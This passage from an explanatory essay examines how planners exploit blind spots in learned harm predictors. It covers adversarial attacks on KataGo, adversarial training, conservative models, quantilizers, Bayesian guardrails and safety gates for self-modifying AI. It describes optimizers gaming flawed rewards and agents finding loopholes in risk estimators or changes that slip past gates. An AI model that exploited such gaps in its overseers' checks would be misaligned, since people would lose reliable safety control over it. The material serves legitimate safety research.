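where s is a scene, a is a plan, L measures the predictor's error, and the average covers the scenes the robot will meet. The inner maximization finds the plan that the predictor gets most wrong in each scene. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

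An exact solution with a small enough error would protect the robot from every planner. If no plan in a scene had a true cost more than 0.01 above its predicted cost, a route into a glass door, with a true cost of 1, would have a predicted cost of at least 0.99. A longer search wouldn't help the planner, because the bound covers every plan.

Developers can't check every plan, so they replace the inner maximum with the worst plan that some search finds. The true maximum may be much worse. Suppose the training search tries 1,000 random routes in a scene and finds no false negatives. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 0.3% of such routes are false negatives. A planner that later draws 100,000 routes in the same way could still find up to 300, and it will pick one if it scores best.

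Developers also stop after a limited number of rounds. Each update can move the predictor's worst errors to other inputs, where only another search will find them. The planner keeps searching after the developers freeze the predictor, so any errors it finds then go uncorrected.

The loss also contains the true cost c(s, a), which someone has to determine for every new plan. Attacks on image classifiers mostly don't require new labels, because tiny changes to an image leave its true label the same. But a small change in steering can turn a near miss into a collision, so an altered plan may need a new label.

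### New attackers against a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players surround territory on a board and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a tree search to look ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

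The first attacker needed 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without tree search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The new attacker found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

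This "cyclic" attacker was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman search setting, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. But it loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing well.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses. They expected Go to favor the defender, because KataGo already plays far better than people and an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves. The rules also determine who won, so every failure can be labeled correctly without extra work.

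KataGo's developer was already starting some training games from hand-written ring positions, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, which was the opponent in 18% of the training games, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third defense replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original type of network had caused the weakness.

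The table shows how newly trained attackers did. Their compute includes the training of any earlier attacker they started from.

| Defense | Attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
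| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Same ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Same larger-ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
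| Nine rounds | Attacker from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the team trained the transformer only briefly, while its attacker started from the expensive original one.

The hand-written positions completely stopped the original attacker, but retrained attackers won with variations on the ring. One also found an unrelated way to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newer attacks to the training data, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version.

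The rings look almost the same to a human player. An amateur can defeat all of them by capturing the small group of stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on but did not learn the general defense. A collision predictor trained on hotel doors might likewise miss shop windows.

The defenses made KataGo harder to attack. After the nine rounds, the attacker from outside the series won most games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, which is still enough for superhuman play, but hardly any when it searched 4,096. However, the nine-round version also became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games to the undefended program it had started from when both searched 4,096 positions per move.

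A robot's planner is a weaker threat than these attackers, because the attackers were trained with a reward they got only when KataGo really failed. They also searched far more than a planner that compares 9,000 routes. Even the attacker that used 5% of the defender's compute needed about 1,400 days of processing on a single V100 GPU. A policy trained for millions of steps against a harm score comes closer to that scale.

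### World models that held up

Agrawal and colleagues got the best results for adversarial training, using world models. They fine-tuned DINO-WM, one of the models that Tian and colleagues tested, in two ways.

The adversarial variant solves a version of the min-max problem. It takes a recorded step and changes the latent state and the action slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error. The model then trains on the altered step. The inner search is weak because it takes only one gradient step from a random starting point and caps the size of the change. Two or three gradient steps took longer and gave no consistent improvement.

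The online variant plans against the current model, runs the plan in the simulator, and trains the model on the outcome.

Agrawal and colleagues then ran new searches against the finished models, using 100 gradient steps per plan and replanning as the agent moved. The table gives the share of 50 problems solved on each task.

| Task | Original model | Online variant | Adversarial variant | Original model, cross-entropy method |
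|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

The adversarial variant performed well under the new search, even though its inner search was so weak. The online variant trained on the planner's own plans, with correct outcomes from the simulator, but on two of the three tasks it solved no more problems than the original model. Its predictions had still improved. On PushT, the original model was less accurate on planned trajectories than on recorded ones, and both variants removed this difference. Online training may have lowered the average error without removing the few errors that mattered to the next search.

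Replanning can hide bad plans, so the results for a single plan, reported in an earlier version of the paper, are also informative. With gradient planning, adversarial training raised success from 54% to 82% on PushT, from 24% to 70% on PointMaze and from 10% to 34% on Wall. With the cross-entropy method, success rose from 78% to 94% on PushT but barely changed on PointMaze (90% before and 88% after). On Wall, the team measured 32% success with the original model, less than half the rate its developers had reported, and 30% after adversarial training.

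Part of the gain may therefore come from easier optimization instead of fewer blind spots. The adversarial variant needs no new labels because it trains the model to predict the original step's recorded outcome from the altered action, even though that action would have had a slightly different outcome. This teaches the model that similar actions have similar outcomes, which makes the predicted cost smoother and its gradient more useful. A gradient planner would then find good plans more often even if the model's worst errors remained.

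Reusing recorded outcomes also can't correct errors in the records, such as the wrong position labels in the Wall data, though new outcomes from the simulator could in principle expose them. With the online variant, the cross-entropy method solved 54% of the Wall problems with a single plan, but its success rate on PointMaze fell from 90% to 62%. Training on one planner's failures can evidently make a model worse for another planner.

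### Marking down whatever the search finds

When labels are too expensive, developers can assume that anything the optimizer finds is probably worse than predicted. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues applied this idea to design problems in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). In these problems, a model learns from past experiments to predict how good a design is, and an optimizer then looks for a better one. During training, their method starts from recorded designs, takes 50 gradient steps toward higher predicted value, and lowers the model's predictions at the designs it reaches.

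For predicted harm, where lower is better, the signs are reversed and the training loss becomes

E_data[(ĉ(x) − c)²] + α·(E_data[ĉ(x)] − E_found[ĉ(x)]).

The first term keeps the model accurate on recorded plans. The second raises the predicted harm of the plans the search has found, relative to the recorded ones, much as the conservative safety critic does for actions that its policy favors. If α is too small, the search can still find plans whose harm the model underestimates, and if it is too large, the planner never chooses a plan outside the recorded data. The method therefore adjusts α automatically to keep the difference between the two averages within a set limit.

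Trabucco and colleagues tested this on seven problems, including robot bodies, superconducting materials and DNA sequences. Ordinary gradient search made some designs much worse. For the body of a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 0.29, while the best recorded design scored 0.57. The conservative model was the only method that improved on the best recorded design in every problem, and it was among the best methods on four of the seven. Its results also stayed stable across different numbers of search steps.

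These scores are less reassuring for safety because each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on the one whose true value turned out highest. An engineer can build and test 128 designs and discard the failures, but a robot can't discard a harmful route once it has driven it.

The accompanying proof also doesn't rule out blind spots. It shows that the model's predictions are cautious on average over the designs the search finds, provided that α is large enough, several assumptions about smoothness and the network hold, and the search is no longer than the one used in training. The model can still badly underestimate the harm of a single design. Suppose nine harmless routes each score 0.12, while a route into a glass door has a true harm of 1 but scores 0.001. The average predicted harm is 0.108, which is above the average true harm of 0.1, but a planner that minimizes the score will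 choose the door.

### Twenty rounds instead of three

More rounds should bring training closer to the min-max ideal. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on a reading task. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or did not, which a model then had to classify. Some workers wrote without a model, some tried to fool a fixed model, and others tried to fool a model retrained after every round.

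After four rounds, the model trained on sentences written without a target model was the most accurate. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written to fool a regularly updated model was ahead, with 26% fewer errors than the first. Redwood stopped after three rounds of attack, possibly before adversarial data became worthwhile, but the two tasks are too different to be sure.

The study also bears on Redwood's suspicion that its classifier had learned to recognize the style of the attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained a model on the workers' sentences without the paragraphs, so it had to rely on telltale signs. It guessed the right answer for 75.4% of the ordinary sentences, 69.3% of those aimed at the fixed model and 69.7% of those aimed at the updated model. Redwood had hoped that frequent retraining would make telltale signs less useful. It may have, but the updates alone don't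 explain the drop from ordinary sentences, because the drop was about as large with the fixed model.

The best model reached 84.4% accuracy on a test that experts wrote, compared with 93.2% for people. The experts weren't trying to fool a model when they wrote their sentences, so this figure doesn't measure how well the model would do against a new search.

The rounds come closer to such a test, because in each one the workers searched for failures of a model that had already trained on all the earlier rounds. They fooled the model less often in later rounds, but some still succeeded in round 20, for example with the sentence "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts."

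The adversarial data also gave no advantage on test sentences about other texts, and each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. For the delivery company, the equivalent would be a predictor that improves on the streets where engineers have searched for failures but not in the next city.

### Labels without the harm

A planner's own failures can serve as training data, which is a strong argument for adversarial training. They come from the same search that will be run against the predictor in use, so they don't have the telltale style that Redwood suspected in its contractors' attacks.

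But someone has to find out which of the low-scoring routes are harmful. The company could drive them, but each failure would then be a real collision. A simulator avoids real collisions, but its labels are only reliable if it represents the danger correctly. If its designers left out glass, it will label the route through the door as safe, and adversarial training will reinforce the blind spot. People can also label some plans themselves. For example, an engineer who sees a camera image and a planned route may recognize the door.

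Finding each new failure takes more labels as the predictor improves. If one in 100 selected routes is harmful, the company has to check about 100 routes to find a failure. If adversarial training reduces the rate to one in 10,000, it has to check about 10,000. A fast simulator might do this in minutes, but expert review could use up the budget well before the predictor is safe enough.

Text is often easier to label, because reading a dangerous answer does far less harm than acting on it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025), which filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, make use of this. A language model generates training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, so developers can easily produce new examples and labels when the rules change. But the labels are only as good as the rules and the model that applies them, and new attacks may not resemble the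 generated examples. In 2025, researchers reported that attacks adapted to each defense defeated most of the published language-model defenses they tested.

A defense that fails against determined attackers might still work well enough against an ordinary planner, which doesn't look for harmful outputs on purpose. Developers can find out only by running that planner, or a policy trained on the score, against the frozen filter and labeling the outputs that get through.

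### When the gap narrows

Adversarial training should work best when the planner has few plans to choose from. The drone built by Nguyen and colleagues chose among 64 action sequences. A simulator could run all 64 in every training scene and find the predictor's worst error exactly, without a search. The predictor could then fail only because a new scene differed from the training scenes or because the simulator was wrong. The chemical reactor plan has 900 numbers, so a simulator could not run every possible plan. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2⁹⁰⁰ plans.

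With larger plan spaces, developers need to update the predictor repeatedly and find new failures efficiently. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defense against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways to find varied attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. They also suggest updating the defender while attackers are still learning to exploit it. For a robot, this would mean updating the predictor after each new failure, before the planner can repeat it many times. That is realistic only if someone can label the failure quickly and without an accident.

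The training search should also be at least as strong as the planner that will be used with the predictor. Developers can use the planner itself, running it for longer and from more starting points than it will in service. They should include the planner's reward in the search, because a search that only minimizes predicted harm may miss dangerous shortcuts that earn reward by making a delivery faster.

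A predictor that passes this test can still fail if the planner later becomes stronger. As in the earlier harm classifier example, a larger search can cancel much of the benefit of a tenfold better predictor. If the company installs faster processors that let the robot compare 100 times as many routes, the company has to search for failures again with the larger planner before relying on the old result.

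## Can limited search, cautious estimates or proof do better?

Limited search, cautious estimates and proof can each give a guarantee that adversarial training lacks, but only under assumptions that are hard to meet. Limited search needs a source of plans that is already mostly safe. Cautious estimates need a set of theories about the world that includes the true one. Proof needs an accurate model and a precise definition of harm.

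Adversarial training tries to remove the predictor's errors. Limited search leaves them in place and restricts how strongly the planner can select for them.

### How a small search limits the damage

Suppose the planner draws n routes from a base distribution, such as a model of how human operators drive, and keeps the one with the best score. A random route from this distribution has probability p of being harmful without the predictor noticing. The planner can pick such a route only if at least one of the n routes is of this kind, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the n separate chances:

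P(the chosen route is an undetected failure) ≤ n·p.

This bound doesn't depend on the predictor's scores, so it holds even if a blind spot gives every dangerous route a perfect score. If p is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1% for 100 routes and 10% for 1,000. For 10,000 routes it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

The earlier harm classifier example had the same p, and its failure rates stayed below these bounds. The rates for the two smaller searches would come close to the bounds if the harmful plans that passed the classifier always had the highest rewards.

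A related rule, the quantilizer, comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by their estimated value and picks one at random from the top share q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property. If the base distribution produces action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability at most D(a)/q. Adding this up over all undetected failures gives

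P(the chosen route is an undetected failure) ≤ p/q.

If p is again 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1% for the top 1% of routes, 10% for the top 0.1% and 100% for the top 0.01%, where it guarantees nothing.

To approximate a quantilizer, the robot could draw 10,000 routes, keep the 100 with the best scores and pick one of those at random. The sample contains one undetected failure on average. Even if that route is always among the best 100, the robot picks it only one time in 100. Drawing a million routes and keeping 10,000 would give the same bound, because the risk depends on the share the robot keeps, not on the number it draws.

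At the same 1% bound, the quantilizer also picks somewhat better-scoring routes than best-of-n sampling. On average, 0.5% of the base distribution scores higher than the quantilizer's pick, compared with about 1% for the best of 100. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

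### What limited search gives up

The same bound applies to good plans. If the base distribution produces an excellent shortcut once in 10,000 routes, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will take it at most 1% of the time. The method therefore suits tasks where ordinary plans are almost good enough, but offers little to a company that wants plans no operator would think of.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If a robot makes 100 choices per trip and each has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, about 63% of its trips will include at least one harm. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% at ten steps in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The company could instead apply the rule once per trip to choose a complete plan,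 but the planner would have to generate and score whole trips in advance.

Carey worked out when a quantilizer is the right choice. He treats true performance as the sum of the stated reward and a part the designers omitted. If the omitted part has a known upper limit, a quantilizer gives the best worst-case guarantee. Undetected harm fits this case because it can only lower performance. If the omitted part could be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

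He then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward rather than for moving, and a pinball player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary optimization exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better at the intended task. But plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers on two of the tasks, including pinball, the only one that met the theory's conditions. On the hopping task, a quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat plain imitation.

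Carey suggests two reasons why the quantilizers may fall short of the guarantee in practice. They had only a sample of demonstrations, not the distribution it was drawn from, and a trained network only approximated the best demonstrations.

### Staying close to an imitation

Carey's caveat is serious because the safety bound is useful only if undetected failures are rare in the base distribution. If the robot draws random steering commands, far more than 1 in 10,000 routes may be undetected failures. Careful human driving would be a better base, but nobody has a formula for it, so the company has to train a model to imitate it.

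Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a planner has to stay close to such an imitation, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They measure closeness by KL divergence, as developers of language models do. Suppose the operators never drive into a closed door, but the imitation can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The imitation still closely matches the operators, with a divergence of 0.0001. A planner that raises the probability to 1 in 100 also stays close to the imitation, with a divergence of about 0.04. But the planner's divergence from the operators is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do.

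The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable theory of the demonstrator and gives shorter theories more weight. For any theory that fits the records, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue reward by any means. Both theories fit the records equally well because the event hasn't happened yet. If the second theory takes 20 more bits to describe, it keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight.

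A planner can exploit this by waiting for the event and then switching to a nearly reward-maximizing policy. However safe the demonstrator was, the total divergence from the imitation has an upper limit that depends on the length of the descriptions. More records help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

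Real networks are not ideal imitators. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they found that the original model tended not to assign very low probabilities to simple behaviors, and that the trained model exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. They also note that the experiment doesn't confirm the theory's claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple.

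They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. The robot would stop at an unfamiliar doorway and call an operator, so the planner would have no small probability to amplify. In theory this solves the problem, but the exact method would take too much computation, and they had no way to test it.

### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

A cautious estimate changes the planner's score rather than limiting its search. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that considers many theories about the world and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. The ensemble bounds used for cost critics are a rough version of this, with a few networks in place of all plausible theories.

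Suppose the robot's depth camera reports a gap in a shop front, and the company allows a collision probability of at most 0.05. Three theories are compatible with its records:

| Theory | Plausibility given the records | Collision probability for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps are openings | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Gaps are sometimes glass | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Gaps in shop fronts are nearly always glass | 0.01 | 0.95 |

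The average collision probability, weighted by plausibility, is 0.028, so a guardrail based on the average would allow the route. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two theories, uses the higher of their two estimates, 0.2, and blocks the route. With α = 0.001, it keeps all three and uses the highest estimate, 0.95.

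Let P be the true theory's plausibility before any data arrived. The main result is that if α is smaller than δ·P, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the chance of harm for any action.

The proof first bounds at δ the chance that unlucky data ever pushes the true theory's plausibility below δ times its starting value. Otherwise, its plausibility stays above α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory. The highest estimate among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true theory's.

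The result holds for every action at once, so a planner can't invalidate it by searching harder. The conformal margins discussed earlier don't have this property. The result also holds when the agent collects its own data.

It also offers some protection against blind spots. In the Bayesian calculation, records without glass can't count against the theory that gaps in shop fronts are glass, so its plausibility relative to the other theories stays about the same. But someone has to include that theory in the first place. If the third theory is true and started with a plausibility of 0.02, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.001.

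The method also requires a definition of harm, data that carry information about harm, and an exact calculation of each theory's plausibility. It is overly cautious, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit the resulting loss of usefulness.

### Ten options and an explosion

The team tested the guardrail on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option's average reward depends on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The options with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 choices, and the team ran 10,000 games.

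With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. A 95% guarantee would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is presumably in the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

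The team also tried a guardrail that used the true theory, but explosions were still common when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of causing one. If each action carries a 10% risk, 25 actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The threshold therefore has to account for how many times the agent will act.

The game shows the trade-off clearly, but it is an easy test of the guardrail. A computer can calculate the plausibility of all 1,024 theories exactly, and an agent with ten options can't search very hard.

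### When a network has to estimate the bound

A real robot would face far too many theories to list. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate their plausibility, which would make the guardrail a learned predictor with possible blind spots of its own. The proof doesn't cover this version. If the network gives the glass theory almost no weight, the guardrail will drop it and approve the route.

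The guardrail's search for the most cautious theory can also introduce errors. If the search misses a dangerous theory, the guardrail's estimate will be too low. The team lists as an open question how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a later proposal with many of the same authors, offers a partial reply. It proposes training a system called Scientist AI to explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without giving it goals of its own. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms from an agent's proposed action and block the action if the risk was too high.

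They argue that the correct probabilities are the single best solution to the system's training objective, and that more computing power makes training more likely to come close to them. They would also train the system to estimate how reliable its answers are, to prevent overconfidence.

This is a good reason to expect its average accuracy to improve, but a low average error does not protect against a planner, as the fitted straight line showed. More computing power may also expand the agent's search. Scientist AI is still a research plan, so whether the guardrail would improve faster than the search remains to be tested.

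Removing goals from the guardrail addresses the danger that it might deceive people or try to influence events, but a predictor without goals can still have blind spots.

### A theorem against classifier gates

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) argues that safety decisions should rest on proof instead of prediction. It considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe change with probability TPRₙ. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

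The theorem says that a classifier can't satisfy both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap and δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. The reason is that stricter thresholds also reject more safe changes. At each step,

TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is below 1. If β is 2/3 and the gate lowers δₙ as 1/n², TPRₙ can fall no more slowly than n^(−4/3). The sum of these terms is finite, so the gate eventually stops accepting improvements.

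Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may satisfy both conditions if δₙ falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n·ln² n), which still has a finite sum. He argues that this exception matters little in practice because classifiers accept so few changes over any realistic period. In his example, a classifier given a million proposals and a total false acceptance budget of 1 can accept at most about 87 safe changes, while a verifier could accept 500,000.

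The figure of 87 assumes a poor classifier. It comes from a model in which the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centers are one standard deviation apart. Such a classifier is right only 69% of the time at a balanced threshold. The same formula gives very different results for better classifiers:

| Distance between the curves | Accuracy at a balanced threshold | Safe changes accepted, out of a million |
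|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 87 |
| 2 | 84% | about 2,900 |
| 3 | 93% | about 40,000 |
| 4 | 98% | about 226,000 |
| 5 | 99.4% | about 597,000 |

In the example, the classifier accepts more safe changes than the verifier at a distance of 5. These numbers are probably too favorable to real classifiers, because blind spots make errors at extreme scores more common than a bell curve predicts. The formula also takes the proposals as given. If the system searched for changes that the gate would pass, δₙ would rise, and the classifier would do worse than the theorem allows for.

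### The ball around a safe system

The verifier in the comparison is simple. It starts from parameters θ₀ that a full check has found safe, with every simulated path staying at least a distance m from any obstacle. If changing the parameters by one unit can shift a path by at most L, the verifier accepts new parameters θ whenever

‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The path then shifts by less than m, so it can't reach an obstacle. The accepted parameters form a ball around θ₀.

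The verifier can work only where the theorem's overlap assumption fails, so it does not show that proof can succeed under the theorem's assumptions. The overlap assumption means that any region containing a positive share of the safe changes also contains a positive share of the unsafe ones. The ball contains no unsafe changes, so it would have to contain a zero share of the safe ones, and the verifier would accept practically nothing.

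The rule "accept if the distance is below m/L" is also a classifier, with distance as its only input. Its advantage is a proof that the accepted region is safe. The theorem still applies to gates whose input describes each change too crudely to distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones.

### Eighteen classifiers and much smaller changes

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion paper by the same author, tested 18 classifier setups on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The classifiers ranged from simple linear models to a deep network that classified all its training examples correctly. All 18 failed the two conditions, while the ball verifier accepted 500 of 500 changes without an error.

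The score makes the test look stronger than it is. Most of the classifiers had a fixed threshold and a constant error rate. Any constant error rate above zero adds up to infinity, so these classifiers failed the conditions, but their failures did not test the trade-off that the theorem describes.

The classifiers and the verifier were also tested on different changes. The classifiers were tested on random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01, only about 19% of which were safe. The verifier's 500 changes were about 30 times smaller and all safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same perfect record. When tested on changes of the original size, the verifier accepted none.

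The comparison used only random changes, and Scrivens lists the lack of adversarial changes as a limitation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either kind of gate would work against a system that searches for changes the gate will accept.

In a harder test with a simulated robot arm, the verifier wrongly accepted 6 of 400 changes in one of five runs. A correct proof would rule out such errors, but here L was estimated from sampled changes and multiplied by a safety factor. Both papers are March 2026 preprints by a single author, so the second is not an independent check of the first. The theorem's central inequality is standard mathematics, as Scrivens points out. The claim that safety gates should rely on verification rather than classification goes well beyond what the theorem and experiments support.

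### What a proof covers

A verifier can only prove the property that someone has written down. In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens counted a changed model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text, stayed below twice the original level. A model can meet that standard and still give dangerous advice.

His larger experiment shows how much the definition matters. He fine-tuned a 7.6-billion-parameter model and used the ball to decide which steps could skip a full safety check. When the check used 10 attack prompts, it never rejected a model. When he repeated the training with 50 prompts, the check rejected 20 of the 49 models it examined, and the final model didn't pass.

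*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a broader program, which Bengio and colleagues summarize in three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy meets the specification. If the verifier is sound, every plan it accepts is safe according to the world model, so the planner won't find an exception however long it searches. However, the verifier also rejects every safe plan it can't prove safe.

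The guarantee holds in the real world only if the model is right, and the program allows learned models. Suppose the robot's world model represents a closed glass door as an opening. A verifier could then produce a valid proof that the robot will pass through without a collision. The same would happen with the learned model of the Wall task, which predicted half the true movement. The planner would still be searching for errors in a learned model, but they would be errors about the plan's outcome rather than its harm score.

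Using a probability distribution over many models instead of a single model would help, but it requires the same assumptions as the Bayesian guardrail and has the same approximation problem. Bengio and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the program can succeed, and that some of its guarantees may be probabilistic or hold only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

Proof is more dependable for properties that need no learned model. The company can't easily prove that its robot will recognize glass, but it can build a motor controller that never drives the robot above a set speed. A 40-kilogram robot has 80 joules of kinetic energy at 2 meters per second and 5 joules at half a meter per second. On level ground, limiting the robot to the lower speed would reduce the force of a collision with a glass door even if every predictor scored the door as an opening. It would also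 lengthen a 3-kilometer delivery from 25 minutes to 100.
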